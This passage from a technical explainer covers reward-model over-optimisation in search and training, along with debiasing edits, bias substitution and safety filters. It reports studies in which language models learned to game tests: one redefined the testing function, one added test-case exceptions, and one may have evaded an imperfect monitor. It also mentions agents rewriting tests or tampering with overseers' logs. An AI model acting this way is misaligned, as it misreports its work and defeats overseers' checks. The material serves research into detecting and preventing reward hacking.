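When perplexity guided the search, widening the beam to four lowered Llama's score by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9, while Qwen's hardly changed. With the process reward model, the same change raised Qwen's score by 3.4 points, Llama's by 6.2 and Mistral's by 8.9. Mistral was the weakest policy and so had the most room to improve. It may also have helped that the reward model, Math-Shepherd, is built on a Mistral model.

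The declines are less certain than they appear in the table. Llama's accuracy has a standard error of 1.3 points at a beam width of one and 3.4 at a beam width of four. If the two errors are independent, Llama's 5.4-point decline is about 1.5 standard errors, and Mistral's is about 1.2. The gains under the process reward model are each about two standard errors. These errors include differences between subjects that affect every beam width alike, so comparing beam widths within each subject might give clearer results.

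Dalal and colleagues also traced individual selections. In high-school biology, with perplexity as the score, Mistral's accuracy fell from 63.0% to 59.7% when the beam widened from one to four. On one question, the search dropped a correct prefix for an incorrect one whose score was better by only 0.009. They also examined 25 questions that only the single-sample run had answered correctly, and the wider search's wrong answers consistently scored better than the correct ones. This is weak evidence by itself, because a wider beam selects for low perplexity and would tend to find better-scoring answers even on questions it got right.

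For the process reward model, the study did not reach a point where a wider beam stopped helping. At a beam of four, one run on a single subject took about a week on one graphics processor, so wider beams were impractical. The gains don't contradict the results of Cinquin and colleagues, because Dalal and colleagues compared beam search with a single answer, whereas Cinquin and colleagues compared it with best-of-8. Choosing among several complete answers may provide most of the benefit, so selecting prefixes may add little more.

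### Prompts, code and agents

A search's score can also overstate the improvement when it comes from a small test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is performance on a limited sample. Taneja (2025), in *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem*, used beam search to improve the instructions given to GPT-4o. The program rewrote each prompt in four ways, such as shortening it or adding examples, and kept the two prompts that performed best on a development set. After two rounds on a reasoning task, accuracy had risen from 0.40 to 0.80 on that set and from 0.20 to 0.50 on separate test examples.

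The search therefore produced a real improvement and an inflated estimate of it, but the development set had only five examples and the test set only ten. The gap between development and test accuracy grew by 0.1, equivalent to one test answer.

Programs that write code often use automated tests as their score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that these tests check the outcome and ignore how the program reached it, even though they look more objective than a reward model. The survey classifies exploits by what the policy takes advantage of. The simplest involve surface features such as length, politeness and formatting. Others use made-up reasoning that ends in the right answer, or target the known weaknesses of a particular judge. An agent with tools can go further and change its environment, for instance by rewriting the tests or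 tampering with the logs its overseers read.

This classification limits how far the mathematics results apply to other uses of search. Accuracy counts made-up reasoning as a success if the final answer is right, so it can miss a decline in q. The policies in those experiments also could only write text and had no tests to rewrite, so their results are a poor guide to how much harm a harder search would do in a coding agent.

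### How often does reinforcement learning show a decline?

Each study of language models covers only a few reward models, so no single study can settle how common declines are. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) examined the question in thousands of small simulated environments, including grids for an agent to cross, trees of decisions, and random networks with up to 512 states.

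For each environment they drew two random reward functions. One served as the true reward, and they mixed it with the other in varying proportions to create ten proxies, some close to the true reward and others almost unrelated. They then computed policies for each proxy at increasing optimisation pressure. At low pressure the policy acts nearly at random, and at full pressure it maximises the proxy. They counted a decline whenever the policy at full pressure earned less true reward than one at some lower pressure.

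Fully optimising the wrong reward caused this decline in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That share depends on how the researchers generated the proxies, and it includes declines of any size, so it can't serve as an estimate for real systems. It does show that a decline can occur without a language model or a noisy search, since the researchers could compute the policies almost exactly.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the declines geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The total reward is the sum of each frequency multiplied by its reward. The combinations of frequencies that a policy can achieve form a solid with flat faces, and optimising a reward means moving through it in the direction that raises the reward fastest.

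If the directions of the proxy and the true reward differ by less than 90 degrees, moving straight along the proxy's direction raises both. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can't go straight any further. It then slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and this may lower the true reward.

In a two-dimensional example, optimising a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. A hypothetical policy starts at x = 0 and y = 0, and neither x nor y can exceed 1. The true reward is 2x − 0.5y and the proxy is 2x + 0.5y, so the directions in which they increase fastest differ by 28 degrees. The policy first increases x four times as fast as y, until it reaches x = 1 and y = 0.25, where the true reward is 1.875. After that, it can raise the proxy only by increasing y. When y reaches 1, the proxy has risen from 2.125 to 2.5, but the true reward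 has fallen to 1.5.

The proxy also rises more slowly after the turn, at 0.5 per unit of distance, down from 2.06. Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown as a signal to stop. Their rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and it stops optimisation as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the gain along the proxy's own direction.

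The sine comes from considering the worst possible true reward. If the policy moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the proxy rises at cos φ times its maximum rate. A true reward at an angle θ on the other side of the proxy is then θ + φ away from the direction of movement, and it starts to fall once θ + φ exceeds 90 degrees, which is when cos φ drops below sin θ. In the two-dimensional case, the threshold is 0.47 × 2.06 = 0.97. The gain along the edge is only 0.5, so the rule stops the policy at the turn, where the true reward is at its peak of 1.875.

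In the simulations, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. This happens because the rule stops when any reward function within the angle θ could start to fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

The guarantee also depends on θ. The simulations used a known true reward, so θ could be calculated. A developer would have to estimate it, for example by having experts evaluate a sample of behaviour, and if the estimate is too low, the decline can be as large as without the rule. The rule also needs the frequency of every action in every state, which is hard to estimate in a large environment.

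## Why does removing the unwanted feature from the output leave the search unchanged?

A designer who has spotted an exploit can delete it from the answer, which is simpler than stopping the search early. The designers in the running example do this with the flattering opener. The filter can sit at several points in the pipeline, and its position affects which answers the search returns. The policy stays fixed throughout this section.

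### Stripping after selection

The easiest place to put a filter is at the end. The search runs on the raw text and returns a winner, and the filter then deletes any opener. If a B answer beats three A answers, the filter turns it into a clean answer of quality 5, but the search has already discarded three answers of quality 7.

A filter applied after the search picks a winner can't change which candidate wins, so mean quality is still 5.63 at N = 8 and 4.97 at N = 64, the same as with no filter. At N = 64, 96% of the winners are B answers, and the filter removes all flattery from them before a user reads them.

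### Stripping before the final scoring

The program can instead clean all N answers before it scores them. A B answer then scores 5 and loses to any A answer. But C answers keep their score of 7.5, which is now the highest, so a C answer wins whenever the batch contains one. This happens with probability 1 − 0.95^N. Otherwise an A answer wins, apart from the very rare batch that contains only B answers. Mean quality is therefore

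- at N = 8: 0.337 × 4 + 0.663 × 7 = 5.99
- at N = 64: 0.962 × 4 + 0.038 × 7 = 4.11

Cleaning the text before scoring raises quality by 0.36 points at N = 8 but lowers it by 0.86 points at N = 64. It makes no difference at N = 22, and above that the search returns better answers without cleaning.

The C answers haven't changed, but they win more often because the B answers, which kept them from winning in a large raw batch, no longer compete. B answers are poor, but they are better than C answers. Removing an exploit therefore helps a hard search only if the answers that win next are better than the ones the exploit was selecting. If the filter caught the unsupported claims in C answers and missed the opener, quality would improve at both budgets, to 6.33 and 5.08.

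### Cleaning finished answers but scoring raw prefixes

A tree search also scores prefixes, which a filter written for finished answers may never process. Suppose the first step determines an answer's type, and the process reward model gives that step the raw score of its type. A program samples N first steps, keeps the two with the highest scores, finishes both answers, then strips the opener and returns whichever answer now scores higher.

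At N = 8, late cleaning helps in some cases. If the two surviving prefixes are an A and a B, the program returns the A answer after cleaning. It returns a B answer only when both survivors are of type B, which happens 5.7% of the time. Mean quality is 5.92. At N = 64, both survivors are of type B 84% of the time. Each finished answer then scores 5 after cleaning, and the program has to return one of them, even though about 58 of the 64 first steps it sampled were of type A. With a beam of one, only one prefix survives the first step, so cleaning the finished answer has no more effect than stripping after selection.

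| What the filter cleans before scoring | Mean q at N = 8 | Mean q at N = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only the winner | 5.63 | 4.97 |
| The opener, in finished answers only (beam of two) | 5.92 | 4.85 |
| The opener, everywhere | 5.99 | 4.11 |
| The unsupported claims, everywhere | 6.33 | 5.08 |
| Both exploits, everywhere | 7.00 | 7.00 |

At N = 64, leaving the prefixes raw gives better results than cleaning everything, but only because B prefixes crowd the C prefixes out of the beam.

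In Monte Carlo tree search, filtering finished answers removes the unwanted feature's effect from every average in the tree if the program backs up only the scores of finished text. Versions that score unfinished text need a filter for that text too.

Even cleaning the text before every evaluation only redirects the search. In the earlier PUCT example, the next simulation went to B. With clean text, B's average falls from 0.80 to 0.50 and its selection score from 0.842 to 0.542. If the visit counts stay the same, the next simulation goes to C, whose selection score of 0.8393 is just above A's 0.8389.

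### When does another exploit take over?

Researchers who want to remove a bias usually edit the reward model or its scores, not the text. When ranking finished answers, this has the same effect as removing the feature from the text, because the feature no longer raises an answer's score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to the remaining biases after such an edit.

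A simplified model from their proofs describes each answer by three numbers: x₁ is the exploit that the designers remove, x₂ is another exploit and x₃ is true quality. Across the policy's answers, the three follow a joint normal distribution with means of zero, and the proxy score is R = x₁ + x₂ + x₃. In place of a strict maximum, the selection reweights the policy's answers in proportion to exp(R/β), so a smaller β means harder selection. Removing x₁ from the score then changes the averages among the selected answers as follows:

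- the other exploit changes by −Cov(x₁, x₂)/β
- true quality changes by −Cov(x₁, x₃)/β

The other exploit therefore grows if it tends to appear in answers that lack the first one. For example, the edit doubles the average of x₂, from 0.5/β to 1/β, if each number has a variance of 1, the exploits have a covariance of −0.5, and neither correlates with quality. If the exploits tend to occur together, removing one reduces both. Quality falls if the removed feature was more common in good answers, even though it did nothing to make them good.

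In the running example, no answer has both the opener and the unsupported claims, so their covariance is negative. As the formula predicts, C's share of the winners rises from 23% to 34% at N = 8 when the opener stops counting. The formula doesn't account for the loss of quality at N = 64, because a few high-scoring answers determine the result there, and a normal distribution describes them badly.

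The covariances depend on the policy, so the same edit to the same reward model can improve one policy's results and worsen another's. Lamparth and colleagues use "substitution" more broadly than usual, to mean any change in another bias, including a decrease, when true quality fails to improve. Some of the cases in their proofs involve such a decrease.

They also measured one such correlation in real text, using 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be at fault. After controlling for the model and the post, answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. For these models, a score that no longer rewards length could therefore favour siding with the user.

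### Removing length bias from a best-of-64 search

The most direct evidence for a fixed policy comes from a best-of-64 experiment in the same paper. A language model with 1 billion parameters wrote 64 answers to each question, and five reward models each selected the highest-scoring answer, first with their ordinary scores and then after one of two edits that reduce length bias.

One edit, a calibration method, fits a smooth curve of score against length over the answers to many questions and subtracts it from every score. The other, which Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) introduce in *One Bias After Another*, works inside the reward model. It averages the model's internal activations over long answers and over short ones, takes the difference as the direction p that represents length, and removes that direction from the activation h of every new answer:

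h − (p · h) p

The reward model then computes its score from what remains.

The calibration worked by its own standard, reducing the average absolute correlation between score and length over all answers from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. But a search only compares answers to the same question, and the result within questions was different. The table shows the correlation between score and length within each question, and how often a judge preferred the answers picked with the edited score to those picked with the original one. These preference rates are corrected for length, and a rate above 50% means that the edit helped.

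| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, calibrated | Win rate, calibrated | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.005 | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | −0.011 | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 0.032 | 51.7% |
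| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 0.041 | 51.8% |

After calibration, four of the five reward models gave shorter answers higher scores, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias. This can happen when some questions call for answers that are both longer and higher-scoring. If the score rises by 2 points per 100 words across all answers, but by only 0.5 points among answers to the same question, subtracting the overall trend leaves a penalty of 1.5 points per 100 words among the answers the search chooses between.

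Less reliance on length also didn't guarantee better choices. Removing the direction from the AllenAI model brought its correlation with length close to zero but gave the worst win rate in the table. The smallest Skywork model's choices improved slightly after calibration, even though calibration gave it the strongest preference for short answers. Length may have carried real information about quality for the AllenAI model, or its choices may have shifted towards another exploit. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because length was the only feature it tracked.

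On the GSM8K mathematics problems, calibration lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9% and changed the others' by at most 0.6 points. Removing the direction raised the average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but almost all of that gain came from DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four already had almost no length bias on these problems, and their accuracy moved by at most 0.2 points. The two papers that report these results share several authors, so they count as one piece of evidence. The effects are much smaller than in the running example, where the opener alone is worth 3 points out of 10.

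### Other biases that appear after an edit

Fein and colleagues found signs that earlier attempts to remove length bias had gone too far. For each mathematics question, they prepared a short correct answer, a long correct answer and an incorrect answer about as short as the first. DeBERTa ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one more often when the correct answer was long. Several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, were instead more likely to prefer the incorrect answer when the correct one was long.

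An edit for length can also affect hedging. When Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at ranking those answers above incorrect ones fell by an average of 22.6%. A hedge adds words and lowers the reward, so a score that also penalises length favours dropping it on both counts.

Lamparth and colleagues found a similar pattern when they penalised length during reinforcement learning. Their experiment changed the policy, so it is only indirect evidence about search. With the highest penalty, answers shortened from 204 to 170 tokens on average and accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. On trivia questions, the model's average stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. One measure of sycophancy,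 how often the model changed its answer when a user questioned it, did not change significantly.

The drop in accuracy is large, but its size is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for final accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. The rise in confidence is small, and Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the policy was earning its reward through confidence. They used a single 3-billion-parameter policy with one reward model, so the result shows that removing one bias can do harm elsewhere, but not how often it does.

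A company that builds a counselling model tried to remove many exploits at once. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had a language model list behaviours that their reward model appeared to overrate during training, and collected 20 of them. They built about 15,000 pairs of answers in which the better answer showed none of these behaviours and the other showed at least one, added them to the roughly 30,000 original training examples, and retrained the reward model.

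On an outside benchmark, a policy trained against the new reward model still improved at first and then got worse, while its reward kept rising. Its exploits were mostly different from the first 20. The new reward model's accuracy on ordinary test comparisons was almost the same as the old one's (78.6% against 78.5%), so accuracy did not reveal the change. This experiment again used reinforcement learning, which can move much further from the original policy than best-of-N can, so a search with a modest budget might not have reached the new exploits.

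The same problem occurs in classifiers. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a 2023 finding, the Whac-a-Mole effect, in which training a network to ignore one misleading cue makes it rely more on another. In a search with a fixed score, this substitution needs no retraining, because lowering one candidate's score is enough to promote the next.

No one knows how often substitution happens in practice. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in reward models and related methods. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though two of these declines come from their own best-of-64 experiment. Twelve others reported better quality after optimisation. None of the 30 measured enough of the other biases to establish whether the method had removed a bias or replaced it with another. Some of the improvements may well be real. For instance, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate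 Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) corrects only for length, using a small model that learns how length affects the score, and reports better benchmark results under best-of-N.

### When is stripping enough?

Stripping works if the exploit can be separated from the content, meaning the cleaned answer gets the score its content deserves. The flattering opener meets this condition, and formatting can too. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an experiment that planted a preference for bold text by adding a few training examples in which the bold version of an answer beat an identical plain one. An ordinary reward model trained on this data chose the bold version 89% of the time, and two debiasing methods brought this close to the ideal 50%. Filtering out biased training examples reduced the preference less and made the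 reward model noticeably worse at ranking answers in general.

Agreement with the user is much harder to separate than length or hedging. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a single direction from the activations had worked for length and hedging, but it could not reduce this effect without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. A text filter would have a similar problem, because the agreement is often the answer itself and deleting it would leave nothing to score.

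The score must also be computed on cleaned text at every node where the search makes a choice. This can be difficult for prefixes, because an exploit may be spread over several steps. A filter may then detect it only once the answer is finished, after the search has dropped the alternatives.

Finally, the search must not be able to reach any other exploit, and reward models tend to have many. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) deals with five biases of style alone, including length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the reward model from their training experiment. The audit tested 17 kinds of change that left an answer's length the same, and ten of them raised the reward even though a stronger language model rated the changed answer as worse. These included triple spaces between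 words, an invented quotation from a named official and made-up supporting details. A designer might think to filter out triple spaces, but would need to check the facts to catch the made-up details, which closely resemble the unsupported claims in C answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) points out that existing methods for editing a trained reward model correct a bias that somebody has specified in advance.

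How likely a search is to find an exploit depends on how often the policy produces it and on the search budget. Suppose C answers made up only 0.01% of the policy's output, A answers made up the difference, and the program stripped the opener before scoring. A search with N = 64 would return a C answer 0.6% of the time, and mean quality would be 6.98. With N = 10,000, it would return a C answer 63% of the time, and mean quality would fall to 5.10.

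## Why does a policy trained on cleaned results still get worse?

When the policy stays fixed, the harm from an over-optimised search ends when someone turns the search off. But many developers train the policy on the search results, which carries the search's biases into every later answer. Cleaning the results first changes what the policy learns, but they are still the results the search selected.

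### The loop of search and training

Expert iteration trains a policy by alternating between search and imitation. In each round, the program runs a search using the current policy. The search should find better moves or answers than the policy gives alone, and the program then trains the policy to imitate them. The next search starts from the new policy, so the same search budget can reach answers that were too rare to find in the previous round.

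AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned in this way. Their networks also learned from the results of finished games, which let the loop correct itself. If the network overrated a position, the search steered towards it, the program lost games from there, and the next round of training lowered the estimate.

Language-model loops often lack this correction. If developers train a reward model on human ratings and then freeze it, any answer it overrates stays overrated and becomes more common each round. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) compared frozen reward models with ones that kept learning alongside the agent, though without tree search. In three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), agents trained on a frozen reward model did much worse. Even with continued learning, the true score sometimes dropped for a while as the reward model's score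 rose, especially when the human labels were noisy.

### Five rounds on the running example

A simple formula can stand in for one round of search and imitation. It multiplies the probability of each answer y by the exponential of its score,

p(y) → p(y) · exp(R(y))

and then divides by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The result is the policy with the highest average score after subtracting its KL divergence from the previous policy, so it describes a fairly gentle search. Each extra point of R makes an answer about 2.7 times as common relative to its rivals.

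Only differences in score matter, so we can leave A's weight at 0.9. In the first round, B scores one point more than A, so its weight grows from 0.05 to 0.05 × e = 0.136. C scores half a point more than A, so its weight grows from 0.05 to 0.05 × e^0.5 = 0.082. The weights now add up to 1.118, and dividing each by this total gives the second row of the table.

| Rounds of training | A | B | C | Mean R | Mean q |
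|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 5% | 7.08 | 6.75 |
| 1 | 80.5% | 12.2% | 7.4% | 7.16 | 6.54 |
| 2 | 64.0% | 26.3% | 9.7% | 7.31 | 6.18 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 47.2% | 10.5% | 7.52 | 5.74 |
| 4 | 22.5% | 68.3% | 9.2% | 7.73 | 5.36 |
| 5 | 10.1% | 83.1% | 6.8% | 7.87 | 5.13 |

A filter deletes the opener from everything users read, so the displayed answers never contain flattery. Mean quality still falls from 6.75 to 5.74 after three rounds and to 5.13 after five.

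Five rounds multiply the original probabilities by exp(5R), so five gentle selections equal one that is five times as strong, without any increase in the search budget. After the fifth round, a single answer drawn without any search is about as poor as the winner of a best-of-16 search on the original policy, whose mean quality is 5.12, so turning off the search no longer helps. Searching makes the results even worse because B answers are no longer rare. Best-of-8 returned a B answer 34% of the time at the start and 99% of the time after three rounds.

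The example is pessimistic in that the best answer type already makes up 90% of the policy's output, so the loop can hardly improve it. In Go, the search kept finding moves that really were better, and a language model may also gain more from a loop than it loses.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) gives an example of both outcomes. A language model had to explain decisions by naming the features that determined them, and the researchers could compute the true reward exactly. After 150 training steps on the exact reward, the model's average on new test cases rose from 0.73 to 0.87. The researchers also trained it on flawed versions of the reward, and three of the four kinds of flaw led to problems that did not show up in the flawed reward. One version checked only whether the named features were sufficient to explain the decision, so the model learned to name extra features, such as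 eight when only three mattered. Its answers were not unusually long, so a filter for long answers would have missed the change.

### Training on the stripped text

The designers in the running example could also delete the opener from the winning answers before training on them. The policy then never imitates flattery, but it still imitates the poorer content that the search selected because of the flattery. B answers make up 12.2% of the first round's training text. Deleting the opener leaves these answers in the training set, so mean quality after the first round is 6.54, the same as without the deletion.

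A harder search degrades the policy faster. Training the policy to imitate the stripped winners of a best-of-64 search lowers its mean quality to 4.97 in one round, because 96% of those winners are B answers.

The later rounds depend on whether the policy still writes the opener. If training on clean text has stopped it from doing so, B content scores 5 in the next search and soon disappears. Mean quality recovers slightly, to 6.58, then falls again as the C answers spread, because their score of 7.5 is now the highest. The table compares this with training on raw winners and with dropping every B answer from the training set.

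| Rounds of training | Raw winners | Stripped winners | B answers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.54 | 6.54 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 5.74 | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| 5 | 5.13 | 5.79 | 5.79 |
| 10 | 4.99 | 4.32 | 4.32 |

Stripping slows the decline at first but leads to a worse result after ten rounds, just as cleaning the text before scoring made a large best-of-N search worse. Dropping B answers avoids the loss in the first round and otherwise makes little difference.

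Stripping the opener helps less if something other than training keeps supplying it, such as a standing instruction to be friendly. The B content then still scores 8 in every search, and quality falls as fast as it does when the policy is trained on raw winners.

### Language models trained on filtered answers

In real systems, dropping flagged answers can work well. *Steering RL Training* tested this by training Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, on 992 programming problems. The researchers left a loophole that let the model's code redefine the function that tested its solution. Before training, the model did this in 0.09% of its answers. It learned to exploit the loophole after 80 to 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and by step 200 it relied on it in about 79% of its answers to new problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem but redefined the function anyway.

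The researchers then repeated the training with a monitor that recognised every successful exploit, and left the flagged answers out of the updates. This reduced the final exploit rate from 79% to 0.9%. The rate still rose slowly during training, which surprised them because no successful exploit had contributed to an update. They suggest that the cause was correct answers that also redefined the function, which the monitor let through. As these answers became more common, they may have led the policy to produce some full exploits too. When the researchers lowered the reward of flagged answers instead of dropping them, the final rate stayed at about 0%.

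Results were less reliable with imperfect monitors. One monitor was another language model, and its accuracy at spotting exploits fell to about 50% during training. Two of the three runs that dropped the answers it flagged ended with widespread exploitation. In one of them, the answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the monitor did badly at that length. It began to flag nearly everything, and because so few answers remained, the few exploits it missed had a large influence. The trained model may have learned to evade the monitor, but the researchers had too few runs to be sure.

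A monitor also needs information about correctness that the score does not contain. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that when a model is trained on an automatic checker's verdicts, a complete record of the prompts, answers, verdicts and model updates is not enough to determine which accepted answers are correct.

Even an accurate filter can leave harmful material in the training data if it checks only part of each answer. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, by Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, tested this with GPT-4o-mini. Each programming problem came with several test cases, one of them wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating the wrong one as an exception. When the researchers told the model to pass the tests even if this required such an exception, it wrote one 28% of the time.

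They used this output to build a training set of 146 answers that contained no exceptions. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, had a language model check them, and inspected the results by hand. When they trained the model on these answers together with the original instruction, it wrote exceptions less often. When they left the instruction out of the training prompts, it wrote exceptions significantly more often than the untrained model did on new problems of the same kind.

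The likely cause is the reasoning that came before each answer. The final programs were honest, but half the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, and about a third expressed an intention to pass them. Without the instruction, the model may have learned to think this way by default. Training on the programs alone would have shown whether the reasoning was necessary for the effect, but the researchers did not do this.

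The effect also depended on the model. Training without the instruction raised the rate of exceptions in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already wrote many exceptions before training. In every model, though, the rate was higher than after training with the instruction. The researchers tested only one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think the effect almost certainly doesn't explain why leading models exploit tests today. Azarbal has also described the reverse procedure, which aims to reduce misbehaviour by generating answers under a prompt that discourages it and training on them under a more permissive one.

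A similar mismatch can arise in expert iteration. Suppose the program searches with a special prompt, keeps the reasoning chains that led to acceptable answers, and trains the policy to produce them from an ordinary prompt. A filter that checks only the final answers would leave the reasoning unchanged.

Filtering may even fail when the training text has no visible connection to the unwanted trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues prompted a language model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. When they trained a second model on those numbers, it sometimes took on the obsession too. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the original study found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in one open model, while other researchers reproduced it in a second open model. The 2026 paper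 attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. It concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The effect is therefore a weaker reason to distrust filtered data than the reasoning texts, where the problem is visible to any reader.

### When a filter replaces the action before the reward

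If the program scores only the cleaned text, the opener can no longer help poor content get into the training set, but training doesn't discourage the opener either. Suppose a tenth of the A answers began with one. Because the program deletes the opener before scoring, both versions of an A answer score 7, and every update multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. After any number of rounds, a tenth of the A answers still begin with an opener.

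Researchers in robotics and control have studied this problem for years, because their systems often correct dangerous actions before carrying them out. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call such a corrector a shield. A post-posed shield sits between the agent and its environment. It passes on every safe action and replaces every unsafe one. (A shield can also remove unsafe actions from the menu before the agent chooses.)

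One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. Each valve setting must last at least three seconds, and up to two litres can flow in per second, so the shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

Suppose the agent proposes to open the valve at a level of 95 and the shield keeps it closed. The environment returns a reward for the closed valve, and the designer has to decide what the agent should learn about its proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options:

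- The agent receives a punishment for the unsafe proposal. It can then learn to avoid it without ever flooding the tank, although nothing guarantees that the final policy contains no unsafe actions.
- The agent credits the unsafe proposal with the reward that the safe action earned. Opening the valve then looks exactly as good as keeping it closed, so unsafe proposals can be part of an optimal policy.

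In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training. Alshiekh and colleagues do not regard this dependence as a fault, since the shield always catches the unsafe proposals. It becomes a fault if somebody removes the shield or the policy meets a situation the shield doesn't cover.

Training on stripped text avoids this problem because the policy imitates the corrected version. The second option corresponds to reinforcement learning that scores the cleaned text but updates the policy on its own raw output.

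### A drone trained behind a safety filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured how much a policy can come to depend on its filter. They trained a controller to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone, along a figure-eight in five seconds. The controller earned up to one point at each of 250 time steps for being close to the planned path, so the maximum return was 250. The drone also had to obey limits on its position, speed and tilt. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so following it perfectly would have broken them.

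The safety filter used a model of the drone to look 20 steps ahead. If the proposed rotor thrusts would lead to a violation, the filter replaced them with the closest safe ones. Some controllers trained behind this filter. Their training also started each flight from a safe position and subtracted a correction penalty from the reward,

α · ‖proposed action − corrected action‖²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Other controllers trained without the filter, in some cases with a fixed penalty for each violation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained every version five times, tested each one from 100 starting points, and then repeated the tests with the filter switched off.

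| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 222.1 ± 13.7 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 222.2 ± 10.9 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 |

With α = 0.1, the controller flew well with the filter on but hardly at all with it off, because it relied on the filter to keep the drone on course. Tests with the filter on did not reveal this reliance. In those tests, the return was 212.6, slightly higher than for α = 10, and the filter prevented every violation.

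With α = 10, the average return was 210.7 with or without the filter, so the controller had learned to fly without help, although the spread was more than three times as large without the filter. It was still unsafe without the filter, as was every other version, including the one with the strongest penalty. All of them broke the limits once the filter was off, though a larger α led to fewer violations.

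Training behind a filter has advantages if the filter stays on. In the simulation, controllers trained this way broke the limits in about 0.2% of training steps, compared with 83% for the version trained with no filter or penalty. On a real Crazyflie with the filter active, a controller trained with α = 1 reached a return of 316 out of a possible 375, while the one trained with no filter or penalty reached 264.

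The study reports no unfiltered flights for a controller trained behind the filter with no penalty (α = 0), which would test the mechanism most directly. The filter also kept the drone out of dangerous positions during training, so the controller had little chance to learn how to recover from them. The collapse may therefore come partly from this lack of experience, and not only from the missing incentive to propose safe actions.

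### Action aliasing

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses why the incentive is missing. It studies filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. It calls the central problem action aliasing, which means that the filter replaces many different unsafe actions with the same safe action.

Suppose a drone's thrust may not exceed 1. The filter turns proposals of 1.1, 2 and 5 all into 1, so they lead to the same next state and the same reward. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the long-term value of each action, and adjust the policy in the direction that raises this value. A perfect critic gives every proposal from 1 to 5 the same value, so its estimates do not move the policy back towards the safe range. With more than one control, the value is flat only in the direction at right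 angles to the safety limit, so the policy can still learn along the limit.

In one example, Markgraf and colleagues trained a critic on a simulated drone, then used it to improve a policy for 50 steps. Without the filter, the policy found the best action, which was also safe. With the filter, it settled on an unsafe action, and the corrected version of that action was not the best safe one. Aliasing can therefore reduce performance even with the filter on.

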